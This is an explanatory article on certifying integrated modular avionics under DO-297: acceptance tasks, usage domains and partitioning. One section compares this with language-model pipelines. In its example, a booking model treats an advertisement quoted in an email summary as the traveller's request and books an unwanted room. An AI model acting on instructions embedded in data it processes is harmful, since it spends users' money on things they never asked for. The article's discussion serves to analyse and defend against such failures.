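# Incremental certification of integrated modular avionics under DO-297, and its limits for pipelines of language models

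## Shared aircraft computers and how aircraft are certified

Avionics are an aircraft's electronic systems. In integrated modular avionics (IMA), several functions, such as flight management, cockpit displays and cabin air conditioning, run as software on shared computers, whereas in older designs each function had its own computer. Sharing saves weight, wiring and spare parts, but it can also let a fault in one function affect others, so the authorities that approve aircraft want evidence that faults will not spread this way. DO-297, a guidance document that the American standards organisation RTCA published in 2005, describes how an authority can accept the shared computer and each piece of software on it separately, then use those findings when the manufacturer combines them. Engineers who assemble software from several language models face much the same question of how far they can rely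 on separate checks of the parts as evidence about the whole.

### From one computer per function to shared computers

The first avionic devices were the radios of the 1940s, and electronic controllers replaced mechanical ones over the following decades. For most of that time, designers followed a rule that *New Challenges for Future Avionic Architectures* (Bieber, Boniol and colleagues, 2012) summarizes as "one function = one computer". In the paper's example, the flight control system of the Airbus A340, every software function has its own computing hardware, sensors and actuators (the jacks and motors that move things). Engineers call this design, with dedicated links between the computers, a federated architecture.

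Functions in such an aircraft still depend on one another. Flight controls need altitude data, for instance, so their designers have to plan for the loss of the radio altimeter. But these dependencies are deliberate, and engineers understood them well because the computers share so little. From the 1990s, however, airlines wanted better flight management, on-board maintenance systems and larger entertainment systems, and each addition required more boxes, until their weight and volume reached the limits of the airframe. Airlines also had to keep spares of many different computers around the world.

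IMA puts several functions on one set of processors, where they also share power supplies, cooling, back-up hardware, the network and input/output interfaces. The platform is the shared hardware together with the core software (the operating system and its support programs) that manages resources for at least one application. A hosted application is software, sometimes with its own hardware, that performs a function when integrated with a platform.

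The Boeing 777 was the first airliner to use integrated modular avionics, according to Bauer's *Avionics Standards, Software and IMA* (2006), which traces the published concept to ARINC 651, a 1991 industry design guide. The 777's shared system, Honeywell's Airplane Information Management System, combines the processing for functions including flight management, navigation, the primary displays, thrust management and central maintenance (Aviation Today, *Boeing Integrated Avionics Takes Another Step Forward*, 2003). The Airbus A380 involved more suppliers. Its shared platform has 30 replaceable modules and hosts 22 software functions from about 11 companies (Aviation Today, *Integrated Modular Avionics*, 2007). Airbus said it had halved the number of different processor part numbers an airline must stock, and Bieber and colleagues put the number of processing units at half that of earlier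 generations.

Boeing's 787 went further towards a central computer. Its common core system hosts up to 80 functions and replaced more than 100 separate units, according to Boeing's chief systems engineer for the aircraft, quoted in Aviation Today's *Boeing 787* (2005). Before the aircraft flew, Boeing also promised an avionics suite 2,000 pounds (907 kg) lighter than earlier ones.

Neither aircraft runs everything on the shared computers. The A380's flight management software runs on its own computer. The 787's flight control electronics have their own cabinets and power conditioning, which a Honeywell director attributed to the very high criticality of flight control.

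Bieber and colleagues illustrate the reason for that caution with navigation data. Suppose the data travel to the flight controls over a network that also carries maintenance messages. If an unimportant piece of equipment fails, alarms and diagnostic reports about it can overload the network, so the navigation data arrive late or never. The result might be catastrophic although the first failure was trivial. The shared network has created a dependency between the flight controls and the broken equipment that nobody designed. On a federated aircraft, each data flow has its own link, so the alarms would not have delayed the navigation data.

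Sharing therefore makes the hardware less independent and safety harder to prove. If any function can disturb any other through a common resource, engineers cannot prove each function safe separately. To prove the braking software safe, they must know about all the software beside it. Bieber and colleagues write that design and certification then "become a nightmare". The remedy they describe is partitioning, in which the platform reserves a share of memory, processor time and input/output for each application and keeps the others out of it.

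### What an authority certifies

The two most relevant authorities, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), issue type certificates for aircraft, engines and propellers. A type certificate is the authority's finding that a design meets the applicable airworthiness regulations. Each aircraft built to that design also needs its own airworthiness certificate. Airbus applied to the FAA for the A380's type certificate in August 1998 and received it, along with EASA's, in late 2006. Authorities approve later modifications through an amended type certificate or, when another company designs them, usually a supplemental one.

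Aviation authorities don't issue type certificates for software, including operating systems, or for cabinets of processors; they judge them as parts of the aircraft or engine that carries them. Equipment can receive a more limited approval under a technical standard order (TSO), through which the FAA approves an article's design and production. One such order, TSO-C153, covers bare IMA hardware. According to the FAA's *Guidance for Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA) that Implement TSO-C153 Authorized Hardware Elements* (2003), this approval establishes that a module or rack meets minimum hardware performance standards and passes a set of environmental tests. It doesn't cover installation in an aircraft or any function, since the module has no function until somebody loads software. The whole IMA system must still go through a type-certificate project, and the company applying for that certificate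 is responsible for compliance.

This arrangement is a poor fit for hardware that manufacturers intend to sell for several aircraft. EASA has listed the drawbacks of approving IMA only within one aircraft's certificate: the agency's interpretations for a project are not made public, and the platform gains no approval independent of the aircraft, although its modules are designed for reuse. The idea of acceptance arose from these drawbacks. Acceptance is an authority's acknowledgement that a module, application or system meets its defined requirements, and it is useful because it earns credit towards a later certificate.

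The amount of evidence an authority requires for a piece of software depends on what would happen if the function it performs failed. In the safety assessment, the manufacturer assigns the effects of each aircraft function's loss or malfunction to one of five classes named in the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*. The class determines a development assurance level from A to E. For software, that level determines which objectives developers must satisfy in DO-178C, the standard guidance for airborne software (ED-12C in Europe).

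| Failure class | Typical effect | Level | Code that tests must exercise under DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | A | Every condition in a decision, with proof that each one alone can change the outcome |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few occupants | B | Every outcome of every decision |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload | C | Every statement |
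| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | D | No set proportion; tests against the high-level requirements |
| No safety effect | None on safety | E | DO-178C sets no objectives |

Besides test coverage, DO-178C requires plans, reviews and records throughout development, and developers must be able to trace each line of code to a requirement. The International Federation of Airworthiness describes the aim as showing that the software performs its intended functions and no others. Authorities do not require developers to use DO-178C. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), for example, allows an alternative if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety and the agency approves it. A software level describes the care taken in development, so even Level A software comes with no measured failure rate.

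The levels make sharing expensive unless something separates the applications. A maintenance log might need only level D on its own, but if it can overwrite memory that level A flight software uses, its developers have to meet level A too, because its errors can have catastrophic effects.

### How DO-297 came about

In 2001, when the 777 had been flying passengers for six years and Airbus was designing the A380, no common guidance covered the certification of such systems. That year EUROCAE, the European counterpart of RTCA, set up Working Group 60 to write some. In 2002 the group began working with RTCA's Special Committee 200 so that manufacturers on both sides of the Atlantic would have one text. Bauer, of the avionics company Thales, reported in 2005 that the draft was under ballot, and RTCA issued it on 8 November that year as DO-297, *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA) Development Guidance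 and Certification Considerations* (2005). EUROCAE published the European edition, ED-124, as *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA) Development, Guidance and Certification Consideration* (2007). The document is dated May, but EASA gives July.

In *Real-Time Operating Systems and Component Integration Considerations in Integrated Modular Avionics Systems*, a study for the FAA, Krodel and Romanski (2007) found that documented practice for integrating such complex systems was still lacking, despite the success of the 777. They also warned of failures common to several functions, and of dependencies that a federated system would not have.

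DO-297 divides the certification work into six tasks, from accepting a single module to reusing one on another aircraft. It is guidance, so it is not binding by itself, and the authorities were slow to endorse it. The FAA issued a circular on its use in October 2010. EASA fully endorsed it only with *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018), which adds conditions and drops the letters of acceptance that DO-297 provides for individual parts, because EASA has no legal means to issue them. EASA instead grants compliance credit, which is evidence that a component has met certain objectives and that these need not be demonstrated again.

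Section 2.3 of the same EASA document sets out what worries a certifier about IMA:

- A fault in the platform, in a hosted application or in a unit on the network may cause the malfunction or loss of more than one function.
- Some failures may propagate and create several failure conditions.
- The common hardware resources lack independence of design.
- Identical modules, or the network, may all suffer from the same failure, fault or design error.
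- When separate teams have developed and verified the software and hardware independently, nobody has assurance that the system will behave as intended once all the applications are on the platform.
- Poor management of resources may lead to conflicts over access, unpredictable timing or unexpected behaviour.
- Wrong isolation mechanisms, or a wrong configuration of them, may leave the functions without correct partitioning.

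Most of these describe something broken. But a combination of independently verified items may do something that no supplier tested, even if no part is faulty and every supplier has met its specification.

According to EASA, the main purpose of the certification work is to demonstrate that functions on the shared platform are as isolated and independent as they would be in the federated architecture of separate boxes that IMA replaced. This gives engineers a fairly definite target. They have decades of experience with separate boxes, and can check whether a proposed form of sharing lets one function influence another in a way that separate boxes would have prevented.

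### Language models in a pipeline

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text until it can continue a given text plausibly, a small piece at a time. The text it continues is its context window, a single sequence of limited length that holds the instructions of whoever runs the model, the user's request, any documents supplied with it and the output so far. Many models can also trigger actions through tool calls. In a tool call, the model writes the name of another program and the inputs for it in an agreed format, such as a calendar search with a range of dates. Ordinary software around the model recognises the format, runs the program and adds the result to the context window.

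A pipeline consists of several calls to one or more models, whose outputs feed one another and may trigger tools. For example, one model reads a traveller's e-mail and summarises everything relevant to her upcoming meeting in Lisbon, including the trip itself. A second model receives the summary in its context window and books a flight and a hotel through tool calls to a reservation service. The two models may come from different companies, and the second does not need to see the original e-mails. Apart from its training and instructions, the second model has only the summary and the reservation service's responses to work from.

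Developers commonly test such parts separately and then combine them, as avionics suppliers do. The team behind the e-mail model checks that its summaries are accurate, and the team behind the travel model checks that it books what travellers ask for. Suppose a hotel sends a traveller an advertisement urging her to reserve by Friday. An accurate summary would mention this. The travel model, whose tests contained only genuine requests, may treat that line of the summary as a request and book a room she doesn't want, even though both teams' test results are still correct. In aviation, DO-297 gives the integrator who combines separately tested parts written conditions for relying on the earlier results. Each condition, beginning with the isolation of one application from another, is specific enough to check against these two models.

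## The acceptance tasks, from platform to aircraft

When an authority accepts a part under DO-297, it acknowledges only that the part "complies with its defined requirements", according to the definition quoted in the FAA's revised circular, *Integrated Modular Avionics Development, Verification, Integration, and Approval Using RTCA/DO-297* (2013). It typically does so in a letter or on a stamped data sheet. A module is any component or group of components that provides resources to hosted applications, and a platform consists of one or more modules. Acceptance establishes much less than a type certificate does, because a part can meet its own requirements and still be unsuitable for a particular aircraft.

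DO-297 defines incremental acceptance as "a process for obtaining credit toward approval and certification". The authority finds, one at a time, that a module, an application or an "off-aircraft IMA system" (the complete system before installation) complies with specific requirements. The work is divided into tasks, and credit for each task counts towards the final approval. The definition also includes the expected benefit that a manufacturer can add applications or modules to a system and keep the existing ones "without the need for re-acceptance".

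| Task | Subject | Work that arises because the computer is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Module or platform | Develop the shared services and the mechanisms that protect them, and document both for users |
| 2 | Hosted application | Measure its use of resources and check it against the platform's usage domain |
| 3 | Complete IMA system, off the aircraft | Check all the applications together against the usage domain, and check that the configuration gives each what it requested |
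| 4 | IMA system in the aircraft | Little beyond what any avionics system needs |
| 5 | Changed module or application | Trace which other parts the change affects |
| 6 | Reused module or application | Show that the new use stays within the limits of the earlier acceptance |

A new system has to pass through Tasks 1 to 4 before the FAA will approve its installation. The agency does not grant acceptance at a higher task until it has accepted everything below that the task depends on. Tasks 5 and 6 apply only when somebody changes or reuses an accepted part.

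### Who does the work

DO-297 names six roles. The platform supplier provides the hardware and core software. This role includes the company that wrote the operating system, which is often a separate company. The application supplier provides the software for an aircraft function. The integrator puts the applications on the platform and decides how to divide its resources. The applicant, usually the aircraft manufacturer, seeks the certificate. The other two roles are the certification authority and the organisation that maintains the aircraft. One company may fill several roles, but the FAA expects it to meet the same objectives as a group of companies would.

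A supplier can seldom finish the argument for its own part, so much of the process consists of handing over unfinished work properly. *Handbook for Real-Time Operating Systems Integration and Component Integration Considerations* (Krodel and Romanski, 2008), a research report for the FAA, distinguishes between the commitments and the compliance credit that suppliers must record. A commitment is anything about one part that requires action or attention from the supplier of another, such as an assumption, a limitation or a required setting. Compliance credit can be full or partial.

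Partial credit is common. For instance, an operating system vendor can test that its scheduler meets its specification, but it can't show that the specification suits a flight control system it has never seen. The vendor therefore claims partial credit for the objective and describes what remains for the integrator. Because these handovers often cross contractual boundaries, Krodel and Romanski want the companies to agree on them early. They decline to assign particular DO-297 objectives to particular roles, arguing that IMA designs and working arrangements vary too much.

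### Task 1: the platform

A platform supplier usually doesn't know at the start exactly which applications the platform will host, so it has to assume how much memory and processor time they will need and how severe the effects of their failure could be. Much of the cost depends on the assumed severity. According to Krodel and Romanski, the shared hardware and software should meet the level set by the most severe failure condition in the system, so a platform intended for one level A application needs level A core software even if every other application on it is level C.

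Read literally, DO-297 might not allow a supplier to specify the platform before the aircraft functions are settled, because its guidance is to validate each level of requirements before the next one down. EASA nevertheless accepts this order. The supplier develops the platform from assumptions, and the later tasks show that users have kept to the platform's rules and that those rules satisfy the requirements of the whole system.

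The safety assessment can only be partial at this stage, because an empty platform performs no aircraft function and its software therefore creates no aircraft-level hazard. The supplier can still identify ways the hardware might fail, such as overheating or drawing too much power, and work out how the platform would respond. How much each failure matters will depend on the applications and the aircraft.

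Most of the practical work is joining the operating system to the processor and testing the result. A board support package adapts a general-purpose operating system to a particular circuit board, so the two suppliers have to coordinate closely and may go through several versions. Tests then cover the operating system's services, the interfaces and communications, the partitioning, and the health monitoring, which is how the platform detects and responds to faults.

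Task 1 produces an accepted platform and many documents. Under the FAA's circular, these include a module acceptance plan, a requirements specification and a configuration index, which identifies the exact version of everything in the product. The FAA accepts other titles for these documents if the content is there. If a supplier wants a letter of acceptance for a component, the FAA also asks for a data sheet listing the supplier's assumptions, the component's limitations, the software levels of its partitions and the work still needed in Tasks 3 and 4. Krodel and Romanski say the supplier should also pass on known but uncorrected defects. The companies that do the later tasks will probably find the user guide most useful, since it contains the usage domain.

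### The usage domain

The usage domain allows an application supplier to build on a platform without studying its design. EASA defines it as an "exhaustive list of conditions" that users must respect. Compliance ensures that the module meets its functional, performance, safety and environmental requirements, keeps the characteristics in the user guide at the levels the manufacturer guarantees, and still satisfies the airworthiness rules.

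An invented extract from a platform user guide shows the kind of condition involved:

| Subject | Condition |
|---|---|
| Memory | No partition reserves more than 16 MB. All partitions together reserve no more than 48 MB. Applications request no more memory after start-up. |
| Processor time | The schedule repeats every 100 milliseconds. No partition has a time window shorter than 2 milliseconds. The windows of all partitions add up to no more than 80 milliseconds per cycle. |
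| Permitted services | Applications call only the operating system services in Appendix B and never access the hardware directly. |
| Temperature | The air entering the cabinet stays between −15 °C and +55 °C while the platform is running. |

In return, the supplier might guarantee that every partition's window opens within a tenth of a millisecond of its scheduled time and that no application can write to another's memory. The 20 milliseconds that applications may not use are left for the platform's own work, such as self-tests and switching between partitions.

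The guarantees hold if users meet all of these conditions. If the air reaches 60 °C, the platform may still run perfectly well, but nobody has shown that it will, and the supplier's evidence no longer applies.

An exhaustive usage domain is hard to write because the supplier can list only the conditions it knows its results depend on. If the supplier ran all its timing tests with one network interface switched off and didn't realise that this affected the results, the user guide would contain no condition about the interface. An integrator could then follow the whole guide, switch the interface on and lose the timing guarantee without knowing it.

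Different companies can check different conditions. An application supplier can verify by itself that its software needs less than 16 MB. It can't verify the 48 MB total, because that depends on other companies' software, and it may not know which aircraft the platform will fly in or how hot the equipment bay gets. This is much of the reason there are separate tasks for the application, the set of applications and the aircraft.

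Temperature is less simple than the extract suggests, because neighbouring modules in a cabinet warm each other. EASA therefore wants a module's qualification to account for conditions inside the cabinet and every possible arrangement of the modules there. It calls the resulting range of conditions the environmental usage domain.

### Task 2: one application on the platform

In Task 2 the application supplier shows that its software performs its function on the accepted platform and stays within the platform's limits. Suppose the application calculates how much fuel is in each tank. Its supplier asks for 6 MB of memory and a 10-millisecond window in every 100-millisecond cycle. The supplier has to find the longest time the calculation can take, say 7.2 milliseconds, and confirm that the application calls only permitted services. An integrator can use these results to add the application's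 demands to those of other applications.

None of this can be done on paper or on an ordinary desktop computer. The developers can write the code and test much of its logic on a desktop, but the 7.2 milliseconds depend on the processor, the memory hardware, the operating system and the settings of the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. The same calculation might take 3 milliseconds or 12 on another computer. The application therefore needs a reference platform with the hardware and core software that the final system will use. Krodel and Romanski also advise using the compiler settings planned for the final system.

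Engineers often draw software development as a V, with the left arm running down from requirements through design to code and the right arm running up through tests of progressively larger assemblies. In IMA the platform has its own V, and each application has another that begins before the platform's is finished, so the drawing looks like a W. Application developers can work down their left arm using a draft of the platform's interface description. They need the platform itself to work up the right arm, in a version stable enough that their measurements will still be valid when the project ends. The FAA's rule about the order of acceptance follows the same logic, because an application's acceptance relies on the findings about the modules beneath it.

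The application supplier and the integrator share the work of Task 2. They first agree on the minimum resources the application needs. The supplier then tests it with only those resources, because an application that meets its deadlines with the whole processor to itself may miss them in a 10-millisecond window. Tests also cover abnormal conditions and the platform's responses to faults. Projects often run several copies of the platform in parallel, each with a single application, which saves a lot of time.

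Task 2 ends with an application whose demands are known, evidence that it meets its requirements within those demands, and a list of assumptions about the data it will receive. EASA treats a single application on an independently developed platform as a traditional federated system. EASA's IMA guidance begins to apply when somebody adds a second, independently developed application.

### Task 3: the whole set of applications

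Applications that each comply with the usage domain may violate it together. Suppose the integrator wants to host the fuel application, which has a 10-millisecond window, with five others whose suppliers tested them in windows of 20, 18, 15, 12 and 10 milliseconds. All six passed Task 2, but together they need 85 milliseconds per cycle, and the hypothetical platform allows 80.

The integrator can look for slack. If the application with the 20-millisecond window never uses more than 11 milliseconds, a window of 15 would bring the total down to the limit. But its supplier's evidence came from tests at 20, so the supplier has to repeat at least the timing tests with the new setting. Krodel and Romanski have the integrator begin integrating several applications by confirming that each one's configuration is identical to the one in the earlier tests.

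The configuration is therefore a major subject of Task 3. It consists of tables that fix each partition's memory, its place in the schedule and its communication channels, and the operating system enforces whatever they contain. A wrong entry could give the fuel application 4 MB instead of 6 even if every supplier has done its work correctly. EASA treats these tables like software and assigns them the same level as the component that uses them. If a program generates the tables and nothing else would catch its mistakes, the developers must also qualify it by producing evidence that it can be trusted for this purpose. Such a generator needs the strictest of five qualification levels if the tables are for a level A component.

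Krodel and Romanski next have the integrator check how the applications interact. The integrator measures processor load, data bus traffic, competition for input and output, and any overlap in memory, and checks that messages between applications arrive on time. Partitioning should prevent a fault in one application from directly disturbing another, but it can't supply missing data. If the fuel application stops, a flight management application that relies on it has no current fuel figure, and the integrator must show that the flight management software can handle the loss.

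Adding applications one at a time, or in small related groups, makes problems easier to locate. The remedy depends on the cause. In Krodel and Romanski's example of a timing fault, an application that slightly breaks one of the operating system's rules may be simple to correct, but an ignored assumption may force a change to the design of the whole system. If the integrator later finds that the fault is in the accepted operating system's scheduling, this may void all the credit from its acceptance in Task 1.

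Known defects also need reassessment here, because a defect that is minor for a shared service may be serious for one function. EASA asks the applicant to evaluate each open problem report for its effect on every aircraft function that uses the affected resource. The applicant must document any workaround and show that it is effective and that the people concerned have put it in place.

Large aircraft often have several platforms, and integrating them into one system is the last step done off the aircraft. The evidence from Task 3 covers one set of applications, in specific versions and with a specific configuration. It does not show how the system behaves with the aircraft's real wiring, sensors and power supply.

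### Task 4: the aircraft

Task 4 installs the system in the aircraft and integrates it with everything it connects to. EASA finds little in it that is specific to IMA, since federated computers also have to work with real sensors and a real crew. It allows an applicant to treat Task 4 as outside the agency's IMA guidance, provided that other recognised processes cover the integration with the aircraft and that Task 3 is complete, with nothing deferred.

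Some evidence can only come from the assembled system. If the failure of a function could prevent the aircraft from flying on and landing safely, the FAA wants the integrated system tested against lightning and strong radio fields, with wiring, hardware and software that represent the actual installation. For functions whose failure would have less severe effects, testing individual equipment may be enough. The FAA also expects the applicant to show in the aircraft that the IMA system and the other electrical systems do not interfere with one another.

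A few of the circular's requirements follow from sharing hardware. Software on a cabinet's processors should not control the circuit breakers that supply the cabinet, because a failed cabinet might then be impossible to switch off. The applicant has to consider what happens in each phase of flight while a function or a whole cabinet restarts.

The FAA also holds the applicant responsible for tracking which versions are installed. Each cabinet may have several approved versions of its hardware and software, and some combinations are not approved for flight. The agency strongly recommends that the system monitor its own configuration and that an aircraft with an invalid combination stay on the ground until somebody corrects the configuration.

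### Room to rearrange the tasks

EASA does not insist on the framework's division into tasks. Applicants may move objectives from one task to another, for example by meeting some of Task 3's objectives during Task 2 or leaving them until Task 4. If they do, they have to describe their own division of the work and show where each DO-297 objective is met.

The most important freedom is that EASA lets applicants integrate and verify applications independently on the platform, if they take account of its properties, especially robust partitioning and resource management. The FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)*, a draft circular for public comment, gives the same permission in almost the same words. The permission matters because one passage of DO-297 can be read as requiring every application to be present when the integrator tests the system.

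The practical case for verifying applications independently is strong, because it lets suppliers work to their own schedules. If each application had to be tested beside all the others, no supplier could finish until the slowest one had delivered, and a late correction to the cabin lighting software might force the flight management supplier to repeat its laboratory tests.

But the results then depend heavily on the platform's ability to keep applications apart. Tests of the fuel application alone can't reveal that another application sometimes delays it, so the argument that no such delay occurs has to rest on evidence about partitioning and resource management. If that evidence has a gap, every independently verified application on the platform is exposed to it. EASA therefore asks applicants to state in the certification plan how much credit they expect from the platform's characteristics.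 Matthews and VanderLeest (2021) point out in *Incremental Assurance of Multicore Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)* that DO-297 predates the use of multicore processors in avionics, which makes delays harder to rule out.

Even when an authority grants all the credit requested, the applicant must still show that it has used every component for its intended function, connected it correctly, and kept within its usage domain and any other limits. EASA leaves this duty with the applicant whatever form the credit takes. If an aircraft manufacturer puts the invented platform in a bay where the air reaches 60 °C, it cannot rely on the platform's acceptance, which covered air only up to 55 °C, and must cool the bay or produce new evidence.

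## Partitioning: how hosted applications are kept apart

Suppliers can rely on separate tests of their applications only if the platform keeps the applications apart. ED-124, the European DO-297, defines partitioning as an architectural technique that gives functions or applications enough separation and independence "to ensure that only intended coupling occurs". Some coupling is intended. For example, the flight management application needs the fuel figure, so the platform cannot isolate it completely.

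EASA sets a stricter requirement called robust partitioning, which means "assuring the intended isolation in all circumstances", including hardware failures, design errors in hardware or software, and anomalous behaviour. The isolation must be equivalent to that of a federated system.

Rushby (1999) had earlier turned this comparison into a "Gold Standard" in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*. A partitioned system should contain faults as effectively as an ideal system in which every partition has its own processor and peripherals, and dedicated lines carry all messages between partitions.

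Application suppliers cannot test software on an ideal system, so Rushby also gave a version they can use, which requires that software in one partition have no effect on the behaviour or performance of software in another. If a platform meets this standard, the fuel application runs identically whether the other partitions are full or empty. Its supplier can therefore test it on the real platform with nothing else installed except stubs, which are small programs that supply the data the application expects and accept its outputs. Taken literally, though, this version would forbid the fuel application from influencing flight management at all. Rushby acknowledged that it needed more work before it could cover applications that exchange data.

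The comparison with separate computers also helps settle which hardware failures partitioning must deal with. Partitioning addresses the hazard that sharing adds. If the processor burns out, the fuel application stops, but it would have stopped on its own computer too, and the remedy is a second copy on another processor. A hardware fault is within the scope of partitioning if it damages the mechanism that separates the applications, since separate computers would have no such mechanism to damage.

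Rushby distinguishes two kinds of partitioning. Spatial partitioning prevents software in one partition from changing another partition's code or private data, or from commanding its devices. Temporal partitioning prevents software in one partition from affecting the service a second partition gets from shared resources, including the speed of those resources and the timing and duration of the second partition's access to them.

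### ARINC 653

Applications on partitioned platforms usually reach the operating system through ARINC 653, an industry specification from the late 1990s. It defines a set of calls, known as APEX (for "application executive"), that a C or Ada program can make. An application uses these calls to start its own processes, read the time, send messages and report errors, but it can't change the integrator's configuration tables.

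The kernel lies beneath the interface and is the part of the operating system that controls the hardware directly. Processors have at least two modes. The kernel runs in supervisor mode, in which every instruction is available. Applications run in user mode, in which the processor will not execute any instruction that could halt it or change the protection settings.

### Memory

In user mode, a circuit called the memory management unit (MMU) checks every memory address the software uses against tables that only the kernel can change. If the fuel application miscalculates a position in a list and tries to write to flight management's memory, the MMU blocks the write and passes control to the kernel. Rushby attributes the loss of the Phobos 1 spacecraft to an error of this kind, in which keyboard data overflowed into the memory of a critical flight control function.

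The MMU doesn't protect the processor's registers, which hold the values and settings currently in use. The partitions share these registers, so the kernel has to save and restore them whenever it switches partitions. If the cabin lighting software changes how the processor rounds numbers and the kernel doesn't save and restore that setting, the fuel application's arithmetic will come out slightly different, even though its memory hasn't been touched.

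The MMU's tables are also vulnerable to radiation, which at altitude sometimes flips a bit in a chip. A flipped bit in an application's data usually harms only that application, but one in the MMU's tables could direct all of a partition's writes into its neighbour's memory. Rushby suggests hardware that checks addresses without translating them, so that it would take two faults to break the partitioning.

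Another method, software fault isolation, doesn't need the MMU. A tool inspects an application's machine code and inserts a check before any memory access whose safety it can't establish in advance. One published implementation slowed programs by only 4 percent. A flipped bit might corrupt an address after the check, and Rushby worked out how much this adds to the risk. Let *p* be the probability that a bit flip hits a given application, and *q* the probability that such a flip makes the application corrupt one of the others. If the fuel application shares its processor with *n* similar applications, a flip is *n* times as likely to hit one of them, but each resulting stray write has only one chance in *n* of hitting the fuel application. The probability that a flip affects the fuel application therefore rises from *p* to *p* + *n* × *pq*/*n*, or *p*(1 + *q*), whatever the value of *n*. If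 *q* is one in a hundred, the risk rises by 1 percent, and Rushby considered an increase of this sort unlikely to matter.

### Processor time

An ARINC 653 platform gives each partition fixed time windows in a repeating schedule. The kernel sets a hardware timer when a window opens and takes back control when the timer expires. If the fuel application gets stuck in a loop, it wastes only the rest of its 10-millisecond window, and flight management's window still opens on time.

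The timer can't account for work done for other partitions during the fuel application's window. Many devices send interrupts, signals that make the processor stop its current work and respond. A broken switch on the cabin lighting panel might send thousands, each taking a little time from whichever partition is running. The integrator can lengthen the windows to allow for a predicted number of interrupts, but a faulty device won't keep to the prediction. Rushby therefore recommends that the platform either hold interrupts back until the window of the partition that uses the device, or do without them and have that partition check the device regularly. According to Krodel's research report for the FAA, *Commercial Off-The-Shelf Real-Time Operating System and Architectural Considerations* (2004), ARINC 653 also recommends regular checking, although some systems use interrupts anyway.

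The cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data, causes a less obvious delay. Partitions normally share it, so if the previous partition has filled it with its own data, the fuel application has to fetch everything again from the slower main memory. The 7.2 milliseconds its supplier measured would then be too low if the cache already held the right data during the tests. The kernel can empty the cache at every switch, which takes time but gives each partition the same starting point. Alternatively, the supplier can measure the application under the worst cache conditions it can arrange. On a processor with several cores, partitions running simultaneously can also slow one another, and time windows on each core do not prevent this.

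Fixed windows are predictable but inflexible. If the pilot presses a button just after the relevant partition's window closes, the partition can't respond until its next window. The kernel could instead run the most urgent task first and limit each partition to a quota, say 20 percent of the processor. But a faulty partition might use its quota in many short bursts, and the switching could take more time from the others than the quota itself. Rushby proposes counting the time for each switch against the partition that causes it. Even then, guaranteeing a partition enough time is easier than guaranteeing it that time before its deadline.

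### Messages between partitions

Applications communicate through ports, which are named points for sending or receiving one kind of message. The configuration tables connect each sending port to its receivers. The fuel application writes its figure to its own port without specifying a destination, and the platform delivers it to flight management. If the tables contain no connection to the cabin pressure controller, the fuel software cannot send the controller a message, even if it has an error. Each sender also needs its own buffer (a reserved area of memory) at the receiver, because senders sharing a buffer could overwrite each other's messages.

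The sender doesn't wait for an answer. If it did, a crashed receiver could stall it indefinitely, spreading the fault from one partition to another through a permitted connection.

ARINC 653 has two types of port. A queuing port keeps messages in order until the receiver reads them. A sampling port keeps only the most recent message, which suits a quantity such as fuel, where an old figure has little value once a new one arrives. But if the fuel application stops, the sampling port goes on supplying its last figure. The platform reports whether the message is older than a limit set in the configuration tables, but flight management will use the old figure anyway unless its developers made it check that report.

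How long a value stays usable depends on the quantity it measures. Rushby describes a proposal by the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz in which the sender attaches an expiry time to each value. If an engine's oil temperature can change by at most 1 percent of its range per second and the sender promises accuracy within 0.5 percent, each reading expires after half a second. The sender's developers are better placed to work this out than the developers of every application that might use the reading.

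### Devices

Most modern processors control devices such as pumps and sensors by reading and writing particular memory addresses. The MMU can therefore reserve a device for one partition just as it reserves memory. If a fuel pump is reserved for the fuel application, the MMU blocks any stray command to it from the cabin lighting software.

When several applications need the same device, a separate partition can receive their requests, check them and pass on the acceptable ones. The Clementine spacecraft had no such check. Rushby reports that a software fault sent garbage over a shared data line, and an attached device took it as a command to fire all the thrusters without limit.

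A partition that manages a shared device can let faults pass between applications. If it runs a file system for several applications, an error in its code might write one application's data over another's. Many disks and network interfaces also copy large blocks of data into memory by themselves, a technique called direct memory access. On some computers these transfers bypass the MMU. If the maintenance application gives the disk a wrong address on such a computer, the disk may overwrite the fuel application's memory even though the MMU is working correctly. One solution is to restrict, in hardware, which addresses the device can reach.

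If a partition's time window closes while it is halfway through a command to a device, the kernel can take the device away, but the device may be in an unusable state for the next partition. This is another reason Rushby prefers to have one partition own each shared device and handle all requests to it.

### Networks

Partitions on different computers that exchange data also share the network between them. In Bieber and colleagues' example, the flood of maintenance alarms delayed the navigation data. Engineers call a transmitter that sends constantly and crowds out the rest in this way a babbling idiot.

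Some networks, including the SAFEbus that links the modules in the Boeing 777's cabinets, prevent this by giving every transmission a fixed time slot. A separate guard circuit, with its own copy of the timetable, blocks a computer from transmitting outside its slots. The protection depends on the guard's clock. In the Time-Triggered Protocol, another network of this type, the guards that Rushby examined took their timing from the computers they guarded. A computer with faulty timing would pass the error to its guard, and could transmit in other computers' slots for a short period. The guard would cut the computer off after a set number of expected messages failed to arrive.

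Fixed slots don't suit computers that transmit whenever something happens, because no circuit can check whether an alarm is genuine without repeating the calculation that led to it. Networks for such computers can limit the rate of transmission instead, as the main networks of the Airbus A380 and Boeing 787 do. The integrator sets a maximum message size and a minimum interval between messages for each stream, and the network's switches discard messages that break either limit. A stream limited to 200 bytes every 8 milliseconds can send at most 25,000 bytes per second, even if its sender malfunctions. The navigation data may still have to wait behind other messages, but the integrator can calculate the longest possible wait. The calculation has to assume that every stream uses its full allowance, because a faulty unit can keep sending useless alarms within its limits.

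### Health monitoring

Many partitioning mechanisms detect faults as a by-product, such as when the MMU blocks a write or the timer interrupts a partition that should have finished. ARINC 653 lists the errors that a platform must detect and handle. According to Krodel, a single process, its partition or the platform's health monitoring software may handle them, and the response can range from a log entry to an alternative action. For a forbidden memory access, the integrator might have the platform restart the fuel partition and shut it down if the error recurs. The other partitions keep their windows in either case.

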